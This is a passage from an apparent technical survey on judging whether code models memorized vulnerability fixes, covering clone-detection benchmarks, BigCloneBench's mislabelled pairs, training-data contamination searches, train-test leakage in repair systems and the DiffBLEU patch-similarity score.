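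Scorers also have to decide how much of a clone a detector must find. Detectors often get the first or last line of a clone wrong, so Sajnani and colleagues accepted any report that covered at least 70% of the known clone's lines. This rule can credit a detector with finding a pair even if its report leaves out the lines where the two pieces differ. CCFinderX cannot match code across an inserted or changed statement, but it still scored 62% on the most similar Type-3 clones in BigCloneBench because the unchanged stretches alone covered enough lines. If the pair were a developer patch and a model's answer, the fix could be in the lines the detector left out.

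### Planting edited copies

Svajlenko and Roy, in *The Mutation and Injection Framework*, close this loophole and avoid manual labelling by making the clones themselves. Their software works in five steps:

1. Choose a random function or block from a large body of real code.
2. Copy it and make an edit of a known type to the copy.
3. Insert the original and the edited copy at random places in two files of another program.
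4. Run the detector on that program and check whether it reports the planted pair, including the edited part.
5. Repeat this thousands of times and report the average recall for each type of edit.

The edits imitate what programmers do to code they have pasted. Six of the 15 kinds change only layout or comments and so produce Type-1 clones. Four change names or literal values (Type-2), and five add, remove or change parts of a statement or whole lines (Type-3). The software can also apply several edits in sequence. In one example, it breaks a line of a factorial function in two, changes a string and adds a comment. The changed string makes the result a Type-2 clone.

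The software keeps edits away from the ends of the copy to make sure that a detector has handled the edit. The detector's report may miss a few lines at either end, but it has to cover the edit.

As mentioned earlier, SourcererCC found every copy in this test. Sajnani and colleagues combined 250 functions, 15 kinds of edit and 10 locations to plant 37,500 clones for each of three languages. NiCad found at least 98% of every type. CCFinderX found between 70% and 78% of the Type-2 clones and none of the Type-3 clones, a weakness that its BigCloneBench results had not shown. Deckard found about 70% of the clones in C but under 40% in Java, apparently because its Java parser was out of date.

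These recall figures can mislead an auditor. One of the Type-3 edits inserts a line with a single statement, and another puts an existing statement inside a one-line `if`. Vulnerability fixes often do the same. The developer patch for the invented function is an inserted line, and `if (len <= cap) memcpy(dst, src, len);` would be an edit of the second kind. The benchmark credits a detector for reporting the edited copy as a clone of the original, so perfect recall on these edits means that the detector reliably matches a patched function to its vulnerable version, which doesn't help an auditor. Svajlenko and Roy's similarity measure ignores names and literal values, so it also misses wrong constants like the one in mruby.

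Planted clones are also simpler than many real ones. By default each has only one edit, because a later edit can undo an earlier one and mixing edits makes the results hard to interpret. A partially memorized fix might combine new names, an extra log call and a different error code. *A Machine Learning Based Framework for Code Clone Validation* (2020) reports better accuracy on planted clones, and suggests this is because they are very similar to one another and easy to recognize.

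The host program may not compile after the insertion, since the planted code can refer to variables and functions that don't exist there. This rules out detectors that run the code, but not those that only read text or syntax. *Evaluating LLMs on Java Code Snippet Adaptation Using a Mutation-Injection Framework* (2026) proposes a related test that does run the code. The researchers plan to alter working code from well-tested projects, have a language model adapt it back, then run the project's own tests and check which alterations the model reversed. An auditor could use a similar setup to test whether an altered fix still works.

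### The construction of BigCloneBench

Svajlenko and Roy recommend testing detectors on real clones as well as planted ones. *Evaluating Clone Detection Tools* does this by comparing results from the mutation method with results from BigCloneBench, which Svajlenko, Roy and colleagues built from 25,000 open-source Java projects. They wanted a large collection that did not depend on existing detectors, and they wanted to reduce arguments over whether two pieces of code are clones. Their solution was to have people judge one method at a time (a method is a function in Java). Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul reconstruct the process:

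1. The creators chose 43 common tasks, which they called functionalities, and wrote a short specification of each. The specification for copying a file is just "copies a file".
2. They wrote 101 example functions that perform these tasks.
3. They searched the projects for keywords associated with each task. For copying a file, these included the library call `FileUtils.copyFile` and the combination of `read` and `write`. The searches for all 43 tasks found 77,933 methods.
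4. Judges decided whether each method performed the task, and accepted 15,290 methods. Their instructions allowed an accepted method to do other things too, even unrelated things.
5. A program paired each accepted method with every other accepted method and every example function for the same task. It recorded all these pairs as true clones and sorted them into types by how much text they shared.

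People were involved in the first four steps, but nobody inspected the pairs. The creators' survey mentions this as a possible disadvantage. Most methods had only one judge. Among methods with several judges, at least one judge disagreed with the others on 14.5%.

Two of the methods that BigCloneBench labels as copying a file have little in common in text or purpose. One is three lines long and prints a program's configuration to the screen. Its only statement, `IOUtils.copy(new FileInputStream(m_snmpConfigFile), System.out);`, copies data out of a file but does not make a copy of the file. The other, called `render`, has 762 lines, of which only a small part copies a file. Because both have that label, BigCloneBench lists them as a true clone pair, and because they share so little text, the pair goes into the band for weak Type-3 and Type-4 clones. A researcher would reasonably assume that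 a pair in this band is two versions of the same function in different syntax.

Pairing also lets a single task dominate the benchmark. In the released version, 3,049 methods are labelled as copying a file. Together with six example functions, they could form 4,664,985 pairs. The benchmark contains all but 36 of these pairs, which make up 54% of its true clones.

### How many of the pairs are wrong

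Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul excluded pairs with one of the creators' example functions from the weak Type-3 and Type-4 band, then sampled 406 of the remaining 8.4 million or so. Each author separately judged whether the two methods in a pair had the same main purpose, and they then discussed the 42 pairs on which they disagreed. They accepted 27 pairs as clones and rejected 379. After weighting the sample to match each task's share of the benchmark, they estimate that 93.9% of the pairs are mislabelled (95% confidence interval 91.5% to 96.2%).

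This estimate depends on their definition of a clone, which excludes pairs of methods that share only a minor task. A looser definition would lower the estimate. Disagreements between the authors affect it less. If all 42 disputed pairs were true clones, the estimate would still be 84.4%.

Some labels are wrong even under a loose rule. Both authors concluded that 219 of the 779 different methods in the sample did not perform the stated task at all. For example, two methods are labeled as transposing a matrix, but one computes distances between points and the other generates a random graph.

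Pairing makes such errors worse, because a pair is right only if both of its methods are. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul both judged that the labelled task was the main purpose of 189 of the 779 methods (24%). If the methods were paired at random, both would pass this test in only about 6% of pairs, close to the share of true clones in the sample. They offer this calculation as an illustration, since the benchmark only pairs methods with the same label.

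The authors disagreed most often over secure hashing, which computes a short fingerprint of some data. They initially differed on 22 of 37 secure hashing pairs, and later decided that two methods could count as clones even if they used different algorithms, such as MD5 and SHA-1. This rule is sensible for finding methods with the same purpose, but developers often fix a vulnerability by replacing a weak hash algorithm with a stronger one, and the rule would treat the vulnerable and repaired versions as equivalent. Correcting the labels in BigCloneBench would therefore not make it suitable for testing whether a detector can recognize that kind of fix.

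### What the benchmark can still measure

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul limit their criticism to one use of the benchmark, in which researchers treat the weak band as a collection of methods that do the same job. They did not examine its use for testing detectors on Type-1, Type-2 and textually similar Type-3 clones, where a pair qualifies by its text and the purpose of the methods doesn't matter. BigCloneBench remains useful there. Sajnani and colleagues measured the following recall figures, in percent:

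| Detector | Type-1 | Type-2 | Very strong Type-3 | Strong Type-3 | Moderate Type-3 | Weak Type-3 and Type-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SourcererCC | 100 | 98 | 93 | 61 | 5 | 0 |
| NiCad | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| iClones | 100 | 82 | 82 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| CCFinderX | 100 | 93 | 62 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Deckard | 60 | 58 | 62 | 31 | 12 | 1 |

The zeros in the last column probably understate the detectors' performance, because most of the pairs counted as missed are not clones. The sharp fall just before that column is real, though. NiCad finds 95% of the pairs with a similarity of 0.7 to 0.9 and only 1% of those from 0.5 to 0.7. The two answers to the invented example that scored about 0.6 on added tokens would fall in the lower band, where the detectors find almost nothing, although the two similarity measures are not identical. A ten-token check is also smaller than the minimum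 clone size in this test.

SourcererCC found 86% of the strong Type-3 clones when both methods came from the same project, but 48% when they came from different projects. Sajnani and colleagues suspect this is because names differ more between projects. A model repairing a function usually keeps the names already in the file, so comparing its fix with the developer patch is more like comparing two methods from the same project. The shared names would make the two fixes more similar, but that wouldn't be evidence of memorization, because a model that had never seen the patch would use the same names.

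### Learned detectors and their shortcuts

Machine-learning detectors depend more heavily on the weak band, which makes up about 95% of the benchmark's true pairs. Researchers use it both to train and to test these detectors. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul reviewed 179 papers that used BigCloneBench as a dataset, and judged that the wrong labels could weaken the claims of 128 of them. Those 128 papers are not necessarily wrong, and many also report results on other datasets.

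For example, ASTNN is a well-known neural network that takes syntax trees as input. Its developers reported a precision of 99.8% and a recall of 88.3% on the weak band, for an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 93.7%. If 93.3% of the pairs labelled as clones are not clones, and ASTNN's predictions stay the same, its precision falls to 6.7% and its F1 score to 12.4%. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul call this a pessimistic scenario, because a network trained on correct labels might do much better.

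A poor detector can also score high on BigCloneBench. The released version has 8.6 million true pairs and 279,000 false ones, so a program that labels every pair a clone gets an F1 score of 98.4%. A program that recognizes only code that copies files finds about 55% of the clones in the weak band.

Yu and colleagues showed in 2022 that names are another shortcut for detectors. As Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul describe the study, Yu's team trained a simple linear model to find semantic clones in BigCloneBench using only the names in the code, and it did about as well as ASTNN and two other neural detectors. When the team replaced the names with neutral ones, the F1 scores of the three neural detectors fell by 16% to 27%. This suggests that the detectors had relied on names, although nobody knows how large the drop would be with correct labels. In an audit of fixes, a detector that relies on names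 would match almost any answer to the developer patch, because the two share most of their names.

*Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations* (2021) tested learned detectors on code rewritten without changing what it does, and concluded that they are unreliable on clones after simple rewrites of this kind. An auditor looking for a disguised fix needs a detector that can recognize such clones.

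Learned detectors can also perform worse on functionality absent from their training data. Kitsios and colleagues (2025) rebalanced BigCloneBench and tested detectors on such functionality, and F1 scores fell. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul warn that wrong labels may also account for some of this drop. Any vulnerability could be unfamiliar to a detector trained on code that copies files and sorts arrays.

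More recent models reproduce the labels in BigCloneBench less well than those in other datasets. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul tested seven embedding models, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B, on balanced samples from several datasets. They measured the area under the curve, the probability that a true pair gets a higher similarity score than a false pair. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On BigCloneBench, the seven models scored between 0.73 and 0.81. On six other datasets, every model scored at least 0.93, and most were above 0.98. The wrong labels in BigCloneBench are a likely reason for the difference.

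Like POJ-104, one of the six, most of the other datasets only require a model to recognize which problem a program solves. The near-perfect scores on them therefore don't show that embeddings can detect a fix.

### Language models as judges of clones

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also gave their 406 pairs to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and asked whether the two methods in each were functionally similar. Its answers matched their own judgments on 394 pairs, or 97%. But they considered only 27 of the pairs clones, so a model that always answered "not similar" would have matched on 93%. GPT-4o judged 18 of those 27 pairs similar, along with three others.

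Seven of the 12 disagreements concerned secure hashing, where GPT-4o rejected pairs with different algorithms or encodings. The authors kept their own labels, but GPT-4o's stricter criterion would be more useful for detecting a security fix. In another pair, GPT-4o identified a logical error in a palindrome-checking method that both authors had overlooked. They corrected that label and one other. A language model can therefore detect a small difference in behaviour that people miss, at least when it has two complete methods to compare.

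GPT-4o gave the same answers in four of five runs and changed one answer in the fifth. It may have seen some of this code in training, since Zhou and colleagues (2025) report a leakage ratio of 55.7% for BigCloneBench.

Language models look worse as judges in the experiments by Liang and colleagues and by Inoue, described in the previous section. All three studies used whole functions, so they provide little evidence of how well a current model would compare two short patches.

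### Other collections

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul recommend against using BigCloneBench's weak band for semantic clones. They list 13 alternatives but stress that these have received less scrutiny than BigCloneBench.

| Collection | Languages | Contents | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticCloneBench | Java, C, C#, Python | 4,000 clone pairs | Stack Overflow votes and two judges |
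| GPTCloneBench | Java, C, C#, Python | 37,149 clone pairs and 19,288 "false semantic" pairs | Nine judges |
| FEMPD | Java | 1,342 equivalent pairs and 852 others | Tests and three judges |
| SeSaMe | Java | 857 pairs with ratings | Eight judges |
| Clone oracle | C and C++ | 66 clone pairs and 1,470 others | Experts and students |
| OCD | Java | 1,000 clone pairs and 9,000 others | Known transformations |
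| CodeNet | 55 languages | 13.9 million programs | Online judging systems |
| Google Code Jam | 20 languages | 2.4 million programs | Contest results |
| Code4Bench | 28 languages | 3.4 million programs | Online judging system |
| CLCDSA | Java, C#, Python | 78,000 programs | Online judging systems |
| POJ-104 | C and C++ | 52,000 programs | Online judging system |
| CF-500 | C | 23,146 programs | Online judging system |
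| XLCoST | Seven languages | About 123,000 pairs of programs | Matching comments |

SemanticCloneBench contains clone pairs taken from Stack Overflow answers. Its creators used NiCad to remove pairs with similar text, and two people checked the rest. The benchmark has no non-clone pairs, so it can measure recall but not how often a detector raises false alarms.

GPTCloneBench extends SemanticCloneBench with code from GPT-3. It uses the label "false semantic" for Type-1 and Type-2 clones, which it excludes from the semantic category because their text is too similar. A researcher could easily mistake these pairs for unrelated code and train a detector to reject near-identical copies, which are the clearest matches in a memorization audit.

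FEMPD pairs Java methods that pass each other's tests. Its 2,194 pairs are presumably the ones Inoue used. SeSaMe is more nuanced than the others because its judges rated goals, operations and effects separately. An auditor could use these ratings to distinguish a patch that rejects an oversized message from one that truncates it. But SeSaMe covers only whole methods, and researchers must choose their own rule for turning the ratings into a yes-or-no label.

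The larger collections come mostly from programming contests and online exercises. A judging system runs each submission on a set of tests, and researchers assume that two accepted solutions to the same problem are clones. The tests give better evidence of shared behaviour than a keyword search does, although they cover only some inputs. The programs are short and self-contained, and may not resemble the code in an operating system or an image library. Some collections, including CodeNet, contain submissions from AtCoder, a contest site whose older terms did not expressly allow reuse for research. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul advise checking the permissions before using such data.

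### Pairs of patches and their origins

All 13 collections contain functions or complete programs. None pairs one patch with another, so they can't be used to measure how often a detector would correctly match two ten-token checks.

A deeper problem is that the benchmarks use "clone" for code with very different origins. In the OCD collection, the pairs labeled as clones are altered copies, made by running ten Java programs through tools that rename variables, rearrange the code, or compile it and reconstruct the source. In the contest collections, most pairs labeled as clones are programs that two people wrote separately for the same problem. An auditor would want to count the altered copies as copying and the separately written programs as independent work, but a detector gets the same credit for matching either.

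A few methods record where similar code came from. The mutation method keeps the original of every planted copy. ForkSim, which the creators' survey also describes, simulates several teams developing their own versions of one program, and logs which changes the teams share and which they make independently. This is closer to how maintainers often copy real security fixes between versions. But ForkSim is meant to test how well detectors find the code that related programs have in common, and its changes are artificial.

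An auditor could adapt the mutation method to patches. Svajlenko and Roy's software accepts custom edits and clone pairs, so the auditor could supply developer patches along with copies that have new names, different error codes or a missing hunk. This would show how much alteration a detector tolerates. Measuring how often the detector mistakes an independent fix for a copy would require separate fixes for the same flaws, written by people who had never seen the developer patches.

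Shen and colleagues calibrated DiffBLEU against human labels, but human judges cannot label a patch's origin from the finished code. When two checks are identical, a person has no more information about their origin than a detector does. That label would have to come from a record of how each patch was written.

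## Searching known code collections for copies and coincidences

A finished patch doesn't show where its code came from, but some developers have published their models' training data. Researchers can search that data for the code that a model writes or for the tasks in a benchmark. A match could still be a coincidence, so they also need to know how often people write the same code independently.

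### Matching a model's output to its training data

Yang and colleagues searched the training data of CodeParrot, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes Python. The data had about five million files, few enough to search in full. They had the model write 20,000 texts of up to 512 tokens each, prompted only with the start-of-text marker. They then ran Simian, with its usual minimum of six identical lines, on the texts and the training files. About 57% of the texts contained a match, with 40,125 different memorized snippets in total, from 6 to 53 lines long.

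Most of these snippets have little to do with repairs. The researchers classified a random sample of 381 by hand, allowing more than one category per snippet. They found documentation in 277, mainly licence and copyright notices, and code logic in 239. But 129 of the 239 were import statements, and only 14 were conditional statements, the category that would include a length check. When the researchers instead prompted the model with the first line of a function, a new sample of 381 had 33 conditional statements, and exception handling rose from 9 to 32. A repair prompt also supplies code, so these figures are probably more relevant to repair.

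Yang and colleagues counted only Type-1 clones. They avoided fuzzy matching because it could flag sequences that anyone using the language has to write, and they considered a verbatim copy stronger evidence than a Type-2 clone. Simian also suited them because it accepts the incomplete code that models often produce. As a result, their count leaves out every snippet with a changed name and every snippet shorter than six lines, which includes almost any single security check.

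The six-line rule also works less well for repairs. CodeParrot had no code in its prompt, so it produced all six lines of every match itself. A model that repairs a function is given the old lines in its prompt and copies most of them. If the invented function were in the training data, Simian would match any answer that kept the six lines below the check, even an answer without the check.

Chen and Jiang (2024), in *Promise and Peril of Collaborative Code Generation Models*, used the same method on models they trained themselves. They started with GPT-2, an older language model whose training data did not specifically include GitHub code, and trained it on Python code from Google, Microsoft and Facebook. They then prompted the models with the opening lines and descriptions of functions from that code. The models copied most from the Microsoft code, which also contained the most duplicates.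 Yang and colleagues had likewise found that CodeParrot repeated a snippet more often the more it occurred in the training data. In the output of a model trained on all three collections together, 6.4% of lines were in blocks copied from the Microsoft code. The share was 8.1% when the Microsoft code came last in the training.

### Looser matching

In *The Fault in our Stars*, Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024) also counted Type-2 and Type-3 clones. They compared models' answers with the official solutions to HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, rather than with training data. Each model wrote 20 answers per problem. The researchers removed the comments, ran NiCad on the answers and solutions, and found evidence of contamination in two models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and CodeGen-2.5.

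Their comparison resembles one between a model's fix and the developer patch, and it has the same weakness. The average HumanEval solution is only 54 tokens long. Two people who independently write solutions that short could easily produce a Type-3 clone, and so could a model that had never seen the solution.

Searching the training data for the solutions avoids part of this problem, because it shows whether a model could have learned a similar solution from that data. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) reports a search of two open training collections, the Pile and the Stack, for solutions to HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP. The search used both surface-level and semantic similarity, and found that solutions to a significant portion of the two benchmarks had leaked into the data.

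### Searching for whole benchmarks

Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, extended the search to 83 software engineering benchmarks. They looked for the benchmark tasks in the training data of StarCoder, an open code model from 2023, which required about 1.7 trillion comparisons. They considered clone detectors but decided against them. Many of the effective ones need labeled training pairs, which did not exist for this task, and some benchmarks contain bug reports as well as code. They chose a method that AI developers already use to remove duplicates from training data, MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing:

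1. Split each text into overlapping pairs of neighbouring tokens.
2. Apply many hash functions to the set of pairs, and keep the smallest value that each function gives. The chance that two texts have the same smallest value equals the overlap between their sets.
3. Group these values into bands, and compare two texts further only if they agree on a whole band.
4. Calculate the exact overlap for the remaining candidates, and flag those above 0.7.

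The overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of token pairs that both texts contain divided by the number that either contains:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Eight annotators then reviewed the flagged matches, with two people on each. They accepted a match as a duplicate if the two texts were identical apart from layout and comments, or did the same job with changed names or small edits. Only 1,950 of the 6,691 flagged matches qualified, and the share varied enormously between benchmarks:

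| Benchmark | Task | Flagged matches | True duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | Program repair | 84 | 84 |
| BigCloneBench | Clone detection | 667 | 513 |
| BigVul-CVEFix | Vulnerability repair | 21 | 14 |
| BugsInPy | Program repair | 322 | 56 |
| SWE-bench | Fixing reported issues | 2,175 | 221 |
| CodeReview (Java) | Code review | 1,330 | 0 |

A researcher who had trusted the 0.7 threshold would have reported heavy contamination of the Java code review benchmark, where every match was false.

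On average, the training data contained 4.8% of the tasks in a Python benchmark, 2.8% in Java and 0.7% in C and C++. A few benchmarks account for much of these averages. The nine program repair benchmarks average 12.5%, mostly because of QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs that all leaked because the training data included someone's copy of its repository. The other eight average about 1.5%. In vulnerability repair, the search found leaks for 14 of the roughly 1,930 tasks in the BigVul-CVEFix set and none of the 50 in two Java benchmarks, Vul4J and VJBench.

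These figures may be too low, because the search compared each task with whole training files. The Jaccard similarity between a short text and a long one is small even if the long one contains the short one word for word. The invented function has 48 distinct token pairs. To reach 0.7, a file that contained an exact copy of it could have at most 68, so the search would find the function only if the file contained little else. C functions usually share a file with many others. Much of the leakage that the search did find came from QuixBugs programs and solutions to online coding exercises, which are often the only code in their files.

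File size may also explain a disagreement about HumanEval. Zhou and colleagues found only three of its 164 problems in StarCoder's training data. That data came from the Stack, where *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* reports significant leakage. CodeGen-2.5, one of the two models that Siddiq and colleagues suspected, was also trained on the StarCoder data. Either the whole-file search missed many solutions, or CodeGen-2.5 wrote some of its matching answers without having seen them.

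Contamination was associated with higher scores. On APPS, a benchmark of programming problems, the seven-billion-parameter version of StarCoder solved 4.4% of the leaked problems at the first attempt and 0.9% of the others. The comparison is weak because only 108 problems had leaked, and even with three attempts the model solved at most 14 of them (13.3%). (The paper gives 108 problems as 10.8% of the benchmark, but 108 out of 10,000 is 1.1%.) Leaked problems may also be easier, since the best-known exercises have the most solutions online. The model still failed on most of the leaked problems, so having a solution in the training data was usually not enough for the model to reproduce it.

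### Why finding the vulnerable code says little about the fix

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VulKey*, ran a similar check on a repair system. They fine-tuned StarCoder to repair vulnerable C and C++ functions, and added a second model that suggests what kind of fix to try. They tested the system on 435 functions from PrimeVul, a dataset of real vulnerabilities. A function counted as repaired only if at least one of 100 attempts was identical to the developer patch, ignoring spaces and comments. The system repaired 31.5% of the functions, and it may have memorized some of those patches.

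Li and colleagues used StarCoder's official search tool and found that 13 of the 435 test samples overlapped with StarCoder's training data. The system had repaired two of the 13. They conclude that memorization had a negligible effect.

The numbers do suggest that having seen the vulnerable code was no advantage. The system repaired 15% of the overlapping functions and about 32% of the rest, although 13 functions are too few for a firm comparison. But the tool searched for the input, which is the vulnerable function, whereas a model that memorized a fix must have seen the repaired version. The two can come apart in several ways:

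| What the training data contains | Exact search for the vulnerable function | Did the model see the fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the file before the fix | Match | No |
| Only the file after the fix | No match | Yes |
| Both versions of the file | Match | Yes, but nothing links the two |
| The commit, shown as changed lines with a little context | Usually no match | Yes, marked as a change |
| A vulnerable function paired with its repair | Match | Yes, as the answer to the same task |

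The case in the second row may be common. Collections of files copied from public repositories often hold the latest version of each file, which for an old flaw is the repaired version. An exact search for the vulnerable function then finds nothing, even though the model trained on the fix. The case in the fourth row matters more now than it did for StarCoder's generation, because newer models, such as Seed-Coder, have trained on tens of millions of commits.

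A looser search fails in a different way, because it cannot distinguish the vulnerable version of a function from the patched one. The two versions of the invented function share 48 of their 57 combined token pairs, a Jaccard similarity of 0.84. Versions of longer functions are even harder to tell apart, and *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2026) found that 43% of the vulnerable functions in PrimeVul have more than 1,024 tokens.

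Searching for text that exists only after the fix would be more informative. In the invented function, this could be the added check and one line on either side, 27 tokens in all. A match would show that the repaired code was in the training data, though not that the model remembered it.

Outsiders cannot run these searches on a model whose training data is secret, so Evertz and colleagues tried to extract the PrimeVul data from the models directly. They gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 a project name, a commit identifier and the first half of the commit message, and asked for the rest. They did the same with the first halves of functions. None of the models completed any of the 100 messages or 100 functions, even when the researchers accepted answers with a 75% overlap in words. The researchers also looked for PrimeVul's repositories in snapshots of Common Crawl, a large archive of web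 pages, and found none. They consider it unlikely that the models trained on this data.

That conclusion seems too strong for fixes. StarCoder's training data came from GitHub and contained some PrimeVul functions, so this code can reach a model without passing through Common Crawl. Reproducing the second half of a long function is also much harder than reproducing one line, so a model could fail this test completely and still have memorized a one-line fix such as `if (len > cap) return -1;`.

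### Fixes that occur in both training and test sets

Fine-tuning a model on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions links vulnerable code to its fix much more closely. If a test function also occurs in the fine-tuning data, the model has been trained on it together with a repaired version.

Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, found that this had happened on a large scale with VulRepair, a well-known repair system from 2022. They became suspicious when the model made repairs that depended on information available only in the repaired code. VulRepair's dataset merges two older collections, Big-Vul and CVEfixes, which share many samples. After removing repeats within each part, Yadav and Wilson found that 796 of the 1,615 test samples were also in the training set. When they ignored the vulnerability-type label at the start of each sample, the overlap rose to 923 of 1,595, or 58%.

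VulRepair's published accuracy was 44%, measured by exact matches with the recorded fix. When Yadav and Wilson removed the samples shared by the training and test sets from the training set and retrained the model, its average accuracy was 9%. When they removed them from the test set instead, it was 13%. If the original model also got about 13% of the unseen samples right, it must have repaired roughly three quarters of the shared ones to reach 44% overall.

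That rough calculation is the best evidence in these corpus studies that a model can reproduce vulnerability fixes it has trained on. It applies to fine-tuning, where a model is trained specifically on a few thousand fixes in the same format as the test. During general training, a fix may appear only once, inside a much larger file.

The recorded fixes also have problems. Yadav and Wilson checked test samples from the ten most dangerous categories of vulnerability and judged only 31% to be both correctly labelled and complete. Some samples include unrelated changes from the same commit as the fix. A model that reproduces one of these changes has very likely memorized it, since the change isn't needed to fix the vulnerability.

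Removing identical samples still leaves different fixes from the same project in both the training and test sets. *SeCuRepair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of separating whole projects by training three repair models on BigVul twice, once with functions assigned to the two sets at random and once with all of a project's functions in the same set. Separating the projects cut the models' exact matches by 88% to 90%, so a model that had matched 20% of the fixes would match only about 2%. CodeBLEU scores fell by 21% to 30%.

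The drop should not be attributed entirely to memorized fixes, because a model also loses legitimate knowledge when it moves to an unfamiliar project. An exact match requires the project's own function names, error codes and constants. When Li and colleagues examined 100 of their system's failures, they attributed 35 to missing information from outside the function, 24 to functions specific to the project and 10 to exact strings or constants. A programmer who fully understood the flaw could fail for the same reasons. CodeBLEU gives credit for the right structure even when the names are wrong, which may be why CodeBLEU scores fell so much less.

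### How often people make the same change

A model could work out a fix independently even if that fix is in its training data, and even a perfect search of the data cannot rule this out. Judging how likely this is requires estimating how often different people independently come up with the same fix.

For some flaws, the general form of the fix is nearly standard. Li and colleagues found that 121 of 234 developer fixes for out-of-bounds writes, in which a program writes past the end of a buffer, added a range check. A model that also adds a range check has only done what most of those fixes do.

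The condition inside the check varies much more. Among the listed fixes, one compares a value with a length called `len`, another uses the height of an image, and a third rejects any message with `payload_size < 22`. The name `len` may be the only sensible choice in its function. But the number 22 comes from the rules of a particular protocol, so a model that wrote it without seeing those rules in its prompt must have learned it somewhere, perhaps from the fix or perhaps from the protocol's documentation.

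Fixes for use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released, vary more. The most common type of edit, adding a function call, accounts for only 27 of 167 fixes. Some of these calls lock an object so that two parts of the program can't use it at the same time, while others count the object's users and keep it until the last one has finished. Because developers can choose between approaches, a model's fix that uses the same approach as theirs is somewhat stronger evidence of memorization than a matching range check.

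Bayes' rule shows how much a match should count. Let *r* be the probability that a model's fix matches the developer patch if the model remembers the patch, and *q* the probability of a match if it does not. Then

odds of memorization after the match = odds before × *r* / *q*

Suppose an auditor starts with even odds of memorization and assumes that a model that remembers the patch always reproduces it, so *r* = 1. If half of all independent attempts would produce the same check, *q* is 0.5, and the match raises the probability of memorization from 50% to only 67%. If only one in a thousand would, the probability rises to 99.9%.

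The corpus studies don't give *q* directly, because Gabel and Su measured whether a sequence occurs anywhere in a large collection of code, not whether two people would write it for the same flaw. The surrounding code can make such a coincidence much more likely, since the invented function has only two lengths to compare. In Gabel and Su's data, short sequences often recurred elsewhere and long ones almost never did, and sequence length should have the same general effect on *q*.

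The number of attempts also matters. If a model with no memory of a patch has a 2% chance of matching it on each independent try, the chance of at least one match in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Li and colleagues count their system as successful if any of 100 attempts matches, so its success rate would be poor evidence of memorization even without their search.

A fix that only adds a short check can reveal little about whether a model understood the bug or memorized its fix. Yang, Zhang and colleagues present one such repair as a sign of understanding. A function in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, used the pointer `descr->fields` without checking that it pointed to anything. The developers added a check for `descr->fields == nullptr` that returns the error "Unexpected numpy data type". The model, based on Qwen2.5, wrote the equivalent check `!descr->fields` and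 returned "Invalid numpy type descriptor". The two patches share 15 of 18 tokens, a score of 0.83 on the overlap measure that SourcererCC uses.

The similarity is weak evidence of memorization, because the function already contained the pointer's name and the call that returns an error. Even the developers' exact error message would not have proved much, since it differs by one word from another message in the same function, "Unsupported numpy data type". The differences are also weak evidence of understanding, because the flaw dates from 2021, well before Qwen2.5, and the model could have been trained on the fix and reproduced it imperfectly.

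Longer matches are less likely to be coincidences, but they don't always identify the source. About 13% of the Linux changes that Ray and colleagues studied were not unique, even though their tool ignored short matches. If a model reproduces one of those changes, it may have learned the text from matching code in another driver or an older release. It would then have memorized the code without necessarily having seen the commit that fixed the flaw.

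## Comparing AI patches with the developers' patches

Most AI companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders usually can't search it for a vulnerability fix. But they can compare a model's fix for an old flaw with the developers' public patch. In September 2026, Shen and colleagues did this for three leading AI agents, using DiffBLEU, a similarity score they had designed for patches. They then built PatchBench, a benchmark that moves and rewrites old vulnerabilities so that agents can't simply reuse the published fixes. Their results show that many AI patches closely resemble the developers' patches, but it is much less certain whether the models remembered them.

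### How DiffBLEU works

CodeBLEU combines token sequences, syntax subtrees and data-flow links, but it compares whole pieces of code, in which a small fix has little effect. DiffBLEU adapts it to patches:

1. Take the added and removed lines of both patches, delete the comments and replace every literal value with a placeholder.
2. Split the lines into tokens, and treat a token on an added line as different from the same token on a removed line.
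3. Compare the tokens with BLEU, and again with the version of BLEU that gives keywords extra weight.
4. Extract the control-flow slice around each patch, meaning the nearby code that decides which statements run, and compare the syntax subtrees.
5. Extract the data-flow slice, which contains the definitions of the variables in the patch and the statements that depend on them, and compare the data-flow links.

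If Δ_r and Δ_c are the changed lines of the developer patch and the AI patch, and *C_r* and *C_c* are the slices around them, then

DiffBLEU = 0.3 · BLEU(Δ_r, Δ_c) + 0.3 · BLEU_weight(Δ_r, Δ_c) + 0.2 · Match_ast(*C_r*, *C_c*) + 0.2 · Match_df(*C_r*, *C_c*)

Shen and colleagues count a patch as memorized if it scores above 0.75.

Step 2 matters because two patches can contain the same tokens and do opposite things. If one patch changes `>` to `>=` and another changes `>=` to `>`, a plain token comparison finds the same tokens in both, while DiffBLEU does not.

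Step 1 makes the score less sensitive to trivial differences, such as the wording of an error message. But it also discards evidence of memorization, such as an unusual number or a comment that matches the developers' word for word.

The table below applies the formula to some answers to the invented function. Each score is the highest the answer could reach, assuming that the formula's first two parts compare only the added line and that the surrounding code matches perfectly.

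| Answer | Score from the changed tokens (at most 0.60) | Highest possible DiffBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| New comment | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Same line from an independent author | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Swapped operands, `if (cap < len) return -1;` | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Truncation | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Braces and a log call | 0.34 | 0.74 |

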